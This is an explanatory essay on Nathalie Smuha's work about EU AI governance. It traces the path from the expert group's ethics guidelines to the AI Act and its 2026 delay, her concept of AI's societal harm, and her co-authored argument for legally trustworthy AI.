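# Nathalie Smuha on legally trustworthy AI and AI's harm to society

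## From voluntary ethics guidelines to the EU AI Act

Nathalie A. Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, the principle that law binds everyone, including those in power, and protects people against arbitrary power. After practising law in Brussels and New York, she worked at the European Commission, which proposes European Union (EU) legislation, and coordinated its High-Level Expert Group on AI from the group's formation in June 2018 until July 2019. She then researched and taught at KU Leuven in Belgium, and her University of Toronto profile now lists her as an assistant professor of law. Much of her writing responds to the European lawmaking that began with a plan for voluntary guidelines and led to the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI.

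### The expert group and its guidelines

When the Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, it did not want a new law. Smuha and Yeung give two reasons in their 2025 book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was only just taking effect, and the Commission could hardly call it outdated already. Industry was also warning that regulation would stifle innovation and push Europe further behind the United States and China. So the Commission convened a group of experts to write voluntary ethics guidelines for companies.

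The Commission chose the group's 52 members through an open competition. About half came from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. Karen Yeung, Smuha's co-author on the 2025 chapter, was a member. Critics objected to the large industry share and to the mandate, since the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, not advice on binding rules.

In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) answered some of this criticism. The group had to aim for consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the others, and members often did not divide by camp on the most controversial points. The longest dispute was over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) among the concerns, and lasted until the final hour of the final meeting. All 52 members signed, and none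 used their right to add a dissenting opinion.

This account comes from the person who had coordinated the work. A consensus rule also gives each camp some power to weaken what it dislikes, even if, as here, the rules allow a vote when consensus fails. Signing meant endorsing the document as a whole, not every sentence in it. Ten days after publication, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, himself a member, wrote about the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* under the headline "Ethics washing made in Europe". Ethics washing means adopting ethical principles to avoid binding rules.

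The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019. It started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises roughly as follows:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans supervise the system.
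- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of the data it uses.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and someone can trace and explain its decisions.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people it affects.
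- Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, future generations and the environment.
- Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

A checklist turned each requirement into questions for developers and for organisations that use AI. The group tested it with volunteers until December 2019 and released a final version in July 2020, when its mandate ended.

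The guidelines also supplied the term "Trustworthy AI", which the group defined as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The December 2018 draft had defined it in only two parts, the first covering fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles, and the second covering technical robustness. The draft received more than 500 comments, many of them complaints that it confused law with ethics, and some readers suspected ethics washing. The group asked a small legal task force to remove the confusion, and the final text makes lawfulness a separate condition.

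But the group then offered guidance on only two of the three conditions. The seven requirements and the checklist explain how to make AI ethical and robust. On lawfulness, the group told developers little more than to obey the laws that apply to them, and left it to others to judge whether those laws were adequate. This matters because an organisation can comply fully with a weak law. If no rule requires a welfare office to explain how its software ranks applicants, for example, the office can lawfully give no explanation.

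In 2019 Smuha did not treat this as a failing. She pointed out that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, that much EU law already applied to AI, and that nobody had ruled out new legislation. She thought law and ethics were both necessary and that neither could replace the other. The same group was also due to write a second document for governments.

### From recommendations to a proposal

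That second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, appeared on 26 June 2019 and contained 33 recommendations by the European Commission's count. Here the group did call for new law. It wanted lawmakers to regulate AI according to risk, and to count risks to society as well as risks to individuals. For applications that posed "unacceptable" risks or threatened substantial harm, it recommended precaution. Public bodies should have to follow the ethics guidelines. For companies, the group asked the Commission to consider several duties:

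- to assess a system's effects, including its effects on fundamental rights, and to consult the people concerned;
- to keep systems traceable and open to audit, and to submit to oversight before a system goes into use;
- to provide effective redress.

Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found that the group had failed to acknowledge questions of power and infrastructure in the digital economy, and faulted its framing and range of expertise.

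A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become Commission president, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. Smuha and Yeung write that we will never know whether the recommendations prompted this. Before proposing legislation, the Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 that took up only part of the group's advice. It proposed new obligations, which drew on the seven requirements, only for high-risk AI systems. According to Smuha and Yeung, it ignored the advice on precaution and largely overlooked the advice on protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

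In an impact assessment, Commission staff then compared options including a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, and a general law with mandatory requirements for high-risk applications. The Commission chose the general law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021.

### How the 2021 proposal worked

The proposal sorted AI systems into four categories and attached different rules to each.

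1. *Unacceptable risk.* The Commission proposed to ban a short list of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The list has since grown to nine, as the European Commission's *AI Act* web page shows.
2. *High risk.* These systems could go on the market only if they met set requirements.
3. *Limited risk.* Here the main duty was disclosure. A chatbot's users, for example, had to learn that they were talking to a machine.
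4. *Minimal risk.* Everything else, which is most AI, faced no new obligations.

Most of the text dealt with the second category. A system could enter it by two routes, both of which remain in the Act. It could be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or it could have a use listed in Annex III. According to a 2026 document on the Council of the EU's register, that list covers eight areas, with specific uses in each. The areas include education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

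A company might sell a city software that scores applicants for a welfare benefit, to help the city decide who is eligible. Annex III of the proposal covered this kind of software, so the high-risk rules would have applied to both the company and the city. Public authorities do use AI in this field. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) examined systems for determining eligibility for disability pensions, among other high-risk uses.

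The company is the "provider", the party that develops a system or puts it on the market, and it had most of the work to do. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the proposal it had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks to fundamental rights;
- use training data that were relevant, representative, complete and free of errors;
- write technical documentation, and build the software so that it kept automatic logs;
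- give the city instructions that stated the system's accuracy and known risks;
- design the system so that a person could oversee it and override a score;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Before selling the software, the company had to carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system met these requirements. The company did this itself for welfare software, since the proposal required an outside body only in limited cases, chiefly for some biometric identification systems and products that already needed outside inspection under safety law. The company then signed a declaration of conformity, affixed the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, and entered the system in a public EU database. It could then sell the software anywhere in the EU, but had to keep monitoring the system's performance and report serious incidents to national authorities.

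The city had lighter duties as the "deployer", the party that uses the system (the 2021 text said "user"). Article 29 required it to follow the company's instructions, make sure that any data it fed in were relevant, watch for problems and keep the logs. If it saw a serious risk, it had to stop using the system and inform the company.

The instructions went to the city, not to the applicant who might lose a benefit because of their score, and the proposal gave the applicant no new rights. Neither organisation had to assess in advance how the system would affect people's human rights. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) urged the EU to require such an assessment, which the expert group had put on its list two years earlier.

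It helps explain these choices that the Commission modelled the proposal on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's system for regulating products such as toys, radio equipment and measuring instruments. Under that system, the law sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. If a manufacturer follows an official standard, its product is presumed to comply with the law, and the manufacturer can often do the checking itself. Authorities step in mostly after the product is on sale.

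This appealed to the EU because companies already knew the procedure, one set of rules would open the whole European market, and engineers could update standards faster than politicians can amend a law. It also suited the EU's broad legal powers to remove obstacles to trade between member states. Smuha and Yeung criticise the method for treating an AI system as a stand-alone product when it may be part of a much larger arrangement of people and institutions. In the welfare case, what happens to an applicant depends on the caseworker who reads the score and the office that hears the appeal, as well as on the software.

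### Adoption and delay

A Commission proposal becomes law only after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament did so in June 2023. By then ChatGPT had made large language models a political issue, and the two institutions added rules for general-purpose AI models to the Commission's draft. They adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the EU's Official Journal published the final version on 12 July.

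The Act was to take effect in stages. The bans came first, in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside regulated products.

Those duties depended on standards that did not yet exist. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. Companies can comply with the Act without the standards, but they then lose the presumption of conformity and have to work out for themselves what the Act's general wording means.

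In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules as part of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records. It entered into force on 27 July, a date that comes from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The main dates are now these:

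| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
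| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the negotiations, spoke of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while the other, Michael McNamara, stressed that the amendment preserved the Act's architecture. Both descriptions are fair. The high-risk category remains, but its duties won't apply to the company selling welfare software until December 2027, more than eight years after the expert group asked for binding rules. In the meantime, the company is still subject to data protection law and the AI Act's bans.

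Smuha developed her main arguments in three works while this law was taking shape. In her 2021 article "Beyond the Individual: Governing AI's Societal Harm", she argued that AI can damage the interests of society at large as well as those of individuals. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (2021), which she wrote with Emma Ahmed-Rengers, Adam Harkens, Wenlong Li, James MacLaren, Riccardo Piselli and Karen Yeung, responded to the Commission's proposal and set out what a law on AI must do to deserve trust. In her book *Algorithmic Rule by Law*, published online in December 2024, she examined how governments can weaken the rule of law when they automate its application.

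## How AI can harm society as well as individuals

Five months after the Commission published its proposal, Smuha (2021) argued in *Beyond the individual* that EU law was poorly equipped to deal with the harm AI can do to society as a whole. To challenge a harmful use of AI, people usually have to show that it infringed one of their own rights or caused them a loss. Smuha thought this left a gap, because no single person is in a good position to complain about harm to society.

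### Three kinds of harm

Smuha starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. The interest may be physical, financial, social or legal, so a breach of someone's rights counts as harm even if they lose no money. Because the setback must be wrongful, a baker who loses customers to a better baker has not been harmed in this sense.

The kind of harm depends on whose interest it is. Smuha's main example is facial recognition software that is biased against people of colour:

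- *Individual harm.* The software wrongly matches a man's face to a suspect's, and the police arrest him. The victim is an identifiable person.
- *Collective harm.* The same thing happens to many people of colour. The collective harm is the sum of what each of them suffers, and they may be complete strangers to one another.
- *Societal harm.* Everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including white people and people whose faces the software never scans. The biased system sets back that interest too.

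Smuha gives two more examples. A political campaign may use personal data to manipulate voters, as in the scandal over Facebook and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. If that distorts an election, it affects even people who never saw the advertisements. And officials who rely on AI output whose legality they can't judge become less accountable, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with them.

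### Why individual remedies fall short

A legal right already covers part of each example: non-discrimination, data protection, and good administration or a fair trial. Smuha gives three reasons why people may never use these rights.

She calls the first the *knowledge gap problem*. People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and if they suspect it, they struggle to prove the cause. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its study of 43 disputes. The US state of Idaho used a formula to set budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and refused to disclose it because it was a trade secret. The people whose support had been cut argued instead that they had had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 a court ordered the state to replace the formula, but fourteen years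 into the dispute the state had still not fully done so.

The *threshold problem* arises when each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Suppose an authority's software makes an error that costs 100,000 people 20 euros each, and that a lawsuit costs 2,000 euros. Anyone who wins but has to pay their own legal costs loses 1,980 euros by suing. Even if the loser has to pay the winner's costs, suing is worthwhile only if 20*p* is greater than 2,000(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning. That requires a chance above about 99%, and the true figure is higher still because a claimant who lost would also have to pay the authority's lawyers. So nobody sues, and total losses of 2 million euros go unchallenged.

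A joint lawsuit would solve much of this. If it cost 200,000 euros, each person's share would be 2 euros, well below the 20 at stake. But the 2 million euros is collective harm, and it doesn't include harm to everyone's interest in having an authority that applies the law correctly. The joint lawsuit would not compensate anyone for harm to that interest.

Smuha's third reason is the *egocentrism problem*. People may agree to a harmful practice because they get something out of it, such as a free service, but the practice can also affect people who never agreed to it. For example, a company can use what it learns from one person's data to target somebody else.

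The GDPR lets people mandate certain organisations to complain to a data protection authority for them, and lets member states allow such organisations to complain without a mandate. But they must still show that some individual's rights were infringed, so consent and lack of knowledge remain obstacles. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) reports that regulators and advocacy groups started lawsuits over AI more often than the people directly affected did. That fits Smuha's account, but it also means that AI harms can sometimes be challenged even when the victims don't sue.

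### Slow harm with many causes

Even a well-funded claimant would find societal harm hard to bring to court, because it tends to appear late. Unlike a wrongful arrest, which happens on a particular day, a loss of public confidence in equal treatment may take years to develop, and by then it is difficult to connect the damage to any one system. The harm also tends to accumulate. One manipulative advertisement will hardly change an election, but millions of them might, and each advertiser can truthfully say that it made little difference.

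This leads to what political theorists call the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Smuha finds it at three levels, which the example of the city's welfare software can illustrate:

- Within the system, one company's model may interact badly with another company's data, and nobody can tell which component caused the error.
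- Within the city administration, a manager buys the software, a technician sets the cut-off score and a caseworker acts on the result.
- Across the country, hundreds of cities may use similar software, and the damage may come from all of them together.

Pi and colleagues found that people were more likely to obtain some remedy when they could trace the harm to a particular actor or decision, and that diffuse harm seemed harder to contest. In a US lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants, the alleged discrimination was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this argument, but the case was still unresolved when the study appeared. The researchers chose well-documented disputes that had attracted public attention, so their sample can't show how much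 harm goes uncontested. Smuha's argument suggests that uncontested harm makes up most of the problem.

### Lessons from environmental law

Pollution has many of the same features. Someone may not know or care about a local factory's emissions, yet the smoke can reach other countries and the damage can outlast everyone now living there. Each release may do little harm by itself. Lawmakers therefore stopped relying only on victims who were willing to sue, and Smuha identifies three mechanisms they added.

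One mechanism in environmental law is public oversight. Before an authority approves a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects, someone must assess those effects, and the public can comment without showing that the project would harm them personally. Another is independent monitoring. The European Environment Agency gathers and publishes information about the state of the environment, which most people and many public bodies could not assess themselves. The last is a set of procedural rights under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 international treaty. Members of the public can obtain environmental information from authorities without giving a reason, take part in decisions, and go to court when authorities ignore these rights or break environmental law.

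For a city that wants to buy software to score benefit applicants, Smuha's proposals would work roughly like this:

| Mechanism | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before buying, the city assesses the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publishes the assessment and invites comments. |
| Oversight during use | The city makes sure that the system meets standards on logging, bias and accuracy, evaluates it regularly, and publishes at least the results of independent audits. |
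| Independent monitoring | A public agency studies how such systems affect society over time. The city would presumably have to supply it with data. |
| Right to information | Anyone can ask the city about the system, even if a private company built it. Exceptions protect privacy and national security. |
| Right to participation | Residents comment on the plan, and the city gives reasons for its decision. |
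| Access to justice | Anyone can go to court if the city skips the assessment, shuts residents out or breaks the rules on AI. They need not show that they suffered harm. |

The last row matters most, because without it a city could neglect the others at little risk. Some recent evidence from the United States supports this. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. In North Carolina, duties that let the state track its own AI systems were already in force, but procedures for challenging and correcting AI decisions were still advisory. The document that tells state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect also states that it creates no enforceable right.

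Environmental law has this weakness too. Smuha notes that in 2017 the UN committee overseeing the Aarhus Convention found that the EU did not fully comply with the convention's rules on access to justice.

### The verdict on the 2021 proposal

Smuha welcomed much of the Commission's proposal. It gave national authorities the job of enforcing rules on high-risk systems, which took some of the burden off individuals, and its public database would make those systems easier to find. But the risk assessments would stay private, and citizens and civil society organisations got no right to complain to the authorities. The proposal contained none of the three Aarhus-style rights and gave nobody the task of studying AI's long-term effects on society.

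She also pointed to four signs that its drafters had thought almost exclusively about individuals:

1. The bans on manipulative AI applied only where a practice caused "physical or psychological harm", so they did not cover manipulation that damaged an election but injured nobody.
2. The proposal judged the risk of each high-risk system in isolation, without counting the cumulative effect of widespread use.
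3. The Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but not because of risks to society as such.
4. Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their physical features) were mostly not on the high-risk list, despite the problems they raise for society.

The first three signs support her reading well. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a similar complaint about AI regulation in general, arguing that it treats risks as attributes of systems and their impacts as fairly local. The fourth sign is weaker because emotion recognition can plainly harm individuals too, so a drafter thinking only about individual harm would still have had good reason to list it.

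### Objections and limits

A sceptic could say that societal harm is just collective harm to a very large group. Smuha herself describes equality as an interest that individuals share. If each of the roughly 450 million people in the EU has that interest, a setback to it looks like 450 million small individual harms.

Her answer is that the interests differ in content, since wanting to live in an equal society is not the same as wanting to avoid discrimination oneself. In a footnote she also cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who regarded society as an entity of its own kind. The interests do differ, but that doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since one person can have both and we could add up either of them. A stronger reply is that the remedies differ. A court can compensate one man for a wrongful arrest, but it can't make an election fair for only one voter. Smuha's legal argument doesn't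 depend on the philosophical one, because the law has a gap if nobody can bring a claim for the setback, however we count the harm.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney, but Smuha concedes that damage to democracy or the rule of law is less tangible. She replies that we can break these values down into parts that are easier to assess, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, which compares countries. But an index can only show that the rule of law in a country has declined, not how much of the decline came from a particular AI system. In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, Thomas and Bartolo (2022) largely agree with Smuha but doubt that anyone could usefully quantify the role of social media platforms in elections.

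This measurement problem has since become part of the law. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which presupposes some kind of calculation, and also lists democracy and the rule of law among the things at risk. Measurement matters less for the Aarhus-style rights, because a judge doesn't have to quantify harm to democracy to determine whether a city published its assessment and answered residents' comments.

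Thomas and Bartolo also worry that governments that want to silence their critics could describe dissent as a societal harm, for instance by calling it disinformation. Most of Smuha's mechanisms are fairly safe from this abuse because they place duties on public authorities and give rights to everyone else. The risk grows if the rules extend to social media, a possibility she wanted lawmakers to explore.

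Smuha acknowledges that different societal interests may need different protection, and that her comparison with environmental law won't always hold. Many of the harms are also not unique to AI, so a law about AI may be the wrong tool. Her most important caveat is that the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to. Those treaties name democracy, equality and the rule of law as EU values, but that does not in itself give the EU the power to make laws about them. The Commission based its proposal on powers over data protection and the internal market. Smuha was unsure whether these could support wider protection for society, and member states might also disagree about what the values require.

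Environmental law offers some encouragement, since the EU's first environmental measures also relied on its internal market powers, and the treaties added a specific environmental power only later. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides a more recent comparison. Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a "systemic risk" must have a significant impact on the EU market. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same internal market power but has no such condition, and it directly lists risks to elections and civic discourse. The internal market power therefore leaves lawmakers more room than the wording of the AI Act suggests.

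### What the Urgenda and SyRI cases show

Courts have sometimes used individual rights to protect society at large. Smuha's example is *Urgenda*, in which a Dutch foundation sued the state over climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life to uphold an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Smuha did not think claimants could rely on this approach everywhere, because courts typically still ask for proof of individual harm.

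SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in areas such as benefits and taxes, is closer to Smuha's subject. Public bodies pooled records on debts, pensions, health insurance and other matters. An agency replaced the names with codes and ran the records through a secret risk model, and analysts at an inspectorate then looked more closely at the people it had flagged. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate reason to fight fraud. But it thought weak privacy protection could make citizens less willing to give the government their data, which would be a harm to society in addition to the harm to the people flagged.

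Smuha cites SyRI as a case in which an individual could rely on a right such as privacy, but most of the claimants were organisations. Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent, and the court said that one claimant, Privacy First, represented all citizens of the Netherlands. The judges reviewed the legislation itself rather than a decision about a particular person. In the Netherlands, at least, the barriers to a lawsuit were lower than Smuha's general account implies.

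The victory had limits. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*, the court refused to make the government disclose the risk models it had used or destroy the data it had collected. The public therefore never learned from the case how SyRI had selected people. A right to information might have changed that. Both lawsuits also needed a suitable individual right and a state policy that people already knew about. It would be much harder to sue a company that secretly manipulates voters, and other countries can have stricter rules on who may sue.

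### Later use of the concept

Thomas and Bartolo soon applied Smuha's distinction to ID.me, a facial identification service for people claiming unemployment benefits in the United States. The software failed to recognise Bill Baine, who went without benefits for months. The number of recipients fell by 40% in the three weeks after the service's introduction, though nobody knows how many of those who dropped out were fraudsters. Besides the losses to individuals, Thomas and Bartolo counted greater inequality and lower trust in public services as harms to society.

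Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) uses the similar term "societal-scale" harm, but defines it by size and focuses mainly on catastrophe, including human extinction. Smuha's definition of societal harm depends more on the kind of interest harmed than on the number of victims. A rigged local election could therefore meet her definition while being far smaller than the harms Critch and Russell have in mind.

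Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, brought both traditions together. They chose their search terms using eight main papers, including Smuha's article, then reviewed 86 academic works and sorted the findings into 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. The categories include democracy and discrimination, as well as warfare and loss of control over AI. Several of the sources closely resemble Smuha's obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising harm and of tracing it to one component. The taxonomy shows how widely these ideas have spread among academics, but the team did not try to judge whether each risk was plausible.

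Hacker and colleagues went further and proposed a test based on how large the damage is, whether it exceeds the sum of individual impacts, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread through connected systems. They say a Norwegian man suffered serious individual harm when ChatGPT falsely linked him to child murder, but that such errors become systemic only when there are enough of them to erode trust in shared sources of information. They use "collective" for harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, whereas Smuha uses it for the sum itself.

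Definitions like these affect what researchers count. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, require coders to record whoever suffered the harm "most directly". The rules define "society" as a broad regional, national or global population, and treat a specific part of a population as a group. The biased facial recognition system in Smuha's example would therefore be recorded as harming an individual or a group, not society. Coders could still select "public interest" in a separate question about the type of damage.

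## What makes a law on AI trustworthy

The expert group told developers to obey the law, but left open whether the law was good enough. Smuha, Yeung and five colleagues took up that question in a response to the Commission's proposal. They wrote the response, dated 5 August 2021, as members of a University of Birmingham research group and submitted it to the Commission's public consultation.

### Why obeying the law is not enough

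Smuha and colleagues argued that "lawful" must mean more than complying with whatever rules exist. Otherwise, a government could make a system more trustworthy by repealing the rules the system broke. They pointed out that the Commission would hardly have proposed a new regulation if complying with existing law had been sufficient. Unlike ethics guidelines, law allows authorities to investigate a breach and an independent court to order compensation, but they can only enforce the rules they have.

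The group therefore defined legally trustworthy AI at two levels. The legal framework must promote fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the AI system operating under it must not damage them. Under a weak law, a conscientious company might still build fair software for scoring welfare applicants, but the software would not be legally trustworthy because applicants would have only the company's goodwill to rely on. Software that violated applicants' rights would not be legally trustworthy either, even under a strong law. Because a company can't make its system legally trustworthy on its own, the concept is more useful for judging legislation than for labelling products.

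To meet the standard, a legal framework has to perform three functions:

- *Responsibility.* It assigns responsibility for the harms and wrongs that AI causes, and protects fundamental rights effectively.
- *Enforcement.* It gives people and authorities effective ways to enforce the rules, which must be clear and consistent with other laws.
- *Democracy.* It gives the public enough information and influence to help shape the rules and hold decision-makers to account.

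These functions correspond to fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, all founding values of the EU. The group could therefore hold the Commission to existing commitments without first defending them.

They found much to praise in the proposal, starting with its binding force. Like Smuha in the article on societal harm, they welcomed public enforcement and the database. They also liked the compulsory logs, the rule that a deployer who puts a system to a new purpose takes on the provider's heavier duties, and the outright bans, which the White Paper had not suggested. But they concluded that the proposal fell short on all three functions.

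### Companies that judge their own risks

On responsibility, *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* mainly criticises the Commission for treating fundamental rights like product safety. In human rights law, a few rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. A government may interfere with the others only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Whoever wants to interfere has to justify it, and an independent body such as a court decides whether the justification is good enough.

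The proposal worked differently. Article 9 required that any risk left after the provider's precautions "is judged acceptable", and the provider made that judgement.

Suppose the welfare company finds in testing that its software wrongly rejects 3% of eligible applicants overall, but 6% of those with a disability. It lowers the second figure to 5% and stops there. Under the proposal, the company could call the remaining risk acceptable and mention it in the instructions to the city. Human rights law would require the city to show why it needed the system and why a less harmful method, such as having a caseworker review every rejection, would not be enough. Discrimination law would still protect the applicants, but they would first have to find out about the higher error rate.

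Smuha and colleagues wanted providers to give a plain-language justification for any interference with rights, and wanted that justification to be open to independent review. They also wanted the people affected to have a say in which risks were acceptable. The GDPR is a precedent, since it requires organisations assessing the risks of processing personal data to ask the people concerned for their views where appropriate.

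It is fair to ask companies to find technical faults, since someone has to make the first assessment and the provider arguably knows the system best. This is a weaker reason to let them decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and some evidence suggests that many are not equipped to do so. Smuha and Yeung recall that when the expert group tested its checklist, most respondents were mystified by being asked to consider fundamental rights at all. However, these were volunteers answering a new question, and companies may learn to answer it once the law requires them to.

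Smuha and her colleagues thought some uses of AI should be banned outright rather than left to companies' risk assessments. Emotion recognition software claims to infer what people feel from their faces or bodies. A study for the Commission's own impact assessment had found that such systems "lack scientific reliability and validity", yet for most uses the proposal only required deployers to tell people the systems were in use. Smuha and her colleagues argued that a technique without a scientific basis can't be necessary for policing. They called for a ban on its use by police and other authorities with coercive powers, and for the proposal's high-risk rules to apply to all other uses.

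### Self-assessment and the missing right to complain

The group doubted that enforcement could rely on companies to check their own systems. It cited as a warning the French manufacturer PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold more than 400,000 of them worldwide. The implants carried the CE mark, which high-risk AI systems will also carry.

The example is less straightforward than it looks, because PIP used an independent German certifier rather than certifying itself. In their later chapter, Smuha and Yeung explain that PIP had chosen a procedure in which the certifier audited the company's quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants. So the case supports outside checks only if the inspector examines the product as well as the management system.

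Smuha and Yeung also cite a comparison of toy safety by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, which relies on manufacturers' self-assessment, than in the United States, which requires independent verification. Recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for dangerous toys, so the gap may overstate the difference in safety. But Smuha and Yeung report that earlier research on workplace injuries also suggests self-assessment is less safe.

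The group also considered human oversight a fragile safeguard. Spanish authorities use a system called VioGén to predict the risk of domestic violence. Smuha and colleagues cite 2014 figures on 15 women who were killed. Fourteen had reported their attacker, and VioGén had rated their risk as low or non-specific. The figures show how dangerous a wrong score can be, but not whether officers would have judged better without the software.

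If all these checks failed, a rejected benefit applicant could still appeal under national law or use their data protection rights. But the proposal gave affected people no way to complain to the authority that supervised the AI rules, or to go to court because the company had broken them. The group asked for both options, and for a right not to be subjected to banned or non-compliant systems. With that right, the company would have owed its duties to the applicant as well as to the regulator.

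Complaints would also have helped the authorities, who can't inspect every system and may not know where to look. The group noted that a lack of money and staff had already weakened enforcement of the GDPR. It also worried about how the new rules would fit with older ones. EU law on police data already required impact assessments and gave people access to a court, but the Commission had not explained how its conformity assessments related to these.

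### Decisions without the public

The expert group had said that the community at large should decide which risks are unacceptable. Under the proposal, the Commission could add uses to the high-risk list after consulting experts, with no role for the public. It could add only uses that fell within the eight areas already on the list. Smuha and colleagues pointed out that the Commission could therefore never add high-frequency trading software, even though such software can destabilise markets.

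Technical standards raised the same problem less visibly. The law might require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leave those writing the standard to define what that means for welfare software. They then have to decide how many wrongful rejections are too many, which is as much a political question as a technical one. Civil society organisations can in principle take part in the standards bodies' work, but few have the money or technical knowledge to do so.

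The group proposed involving the public in revising the list and public-interest organisations in writing the standards, but said little about how this would work. Consultations tend to attract those with the most time and the most at stake, which for AI standards usually means industry. A formal right to comment might therefore change little without funding for public-interest organisations.

### What the final Act adopted

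The EU met some of these demands in the 2024 Act. The 2026 amendment postponed duties but also expanded the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

The comparison below covers the group's response and Smuha's article on societal harm. It uses the Act's 2024 wording and the 2026 changes to bans, dates and oversight.

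| Subject | Demands in 2021 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Response: ban harmful manipulation whatever the type of harm, and let the Commission add bans. Article: cover harm to society. | Article 5 bans manipulation that causes "significant harm" to a person or group, but does not mention society. Only lawmakers can add bans, as they did in 2026. |
| Emotion recognition | Response: ban it for police and similar authorities, and treat other uses as high-risk. Article: add it to the high-risk list. | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Other uses are high-risk, including by police. |
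| Impact assessments | Article: assess effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law before use, publish the result and invite comments. | Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies must assess effects on fundamental rights, from December 2027. Most public bodies publish a summary. They need not invite comments. |
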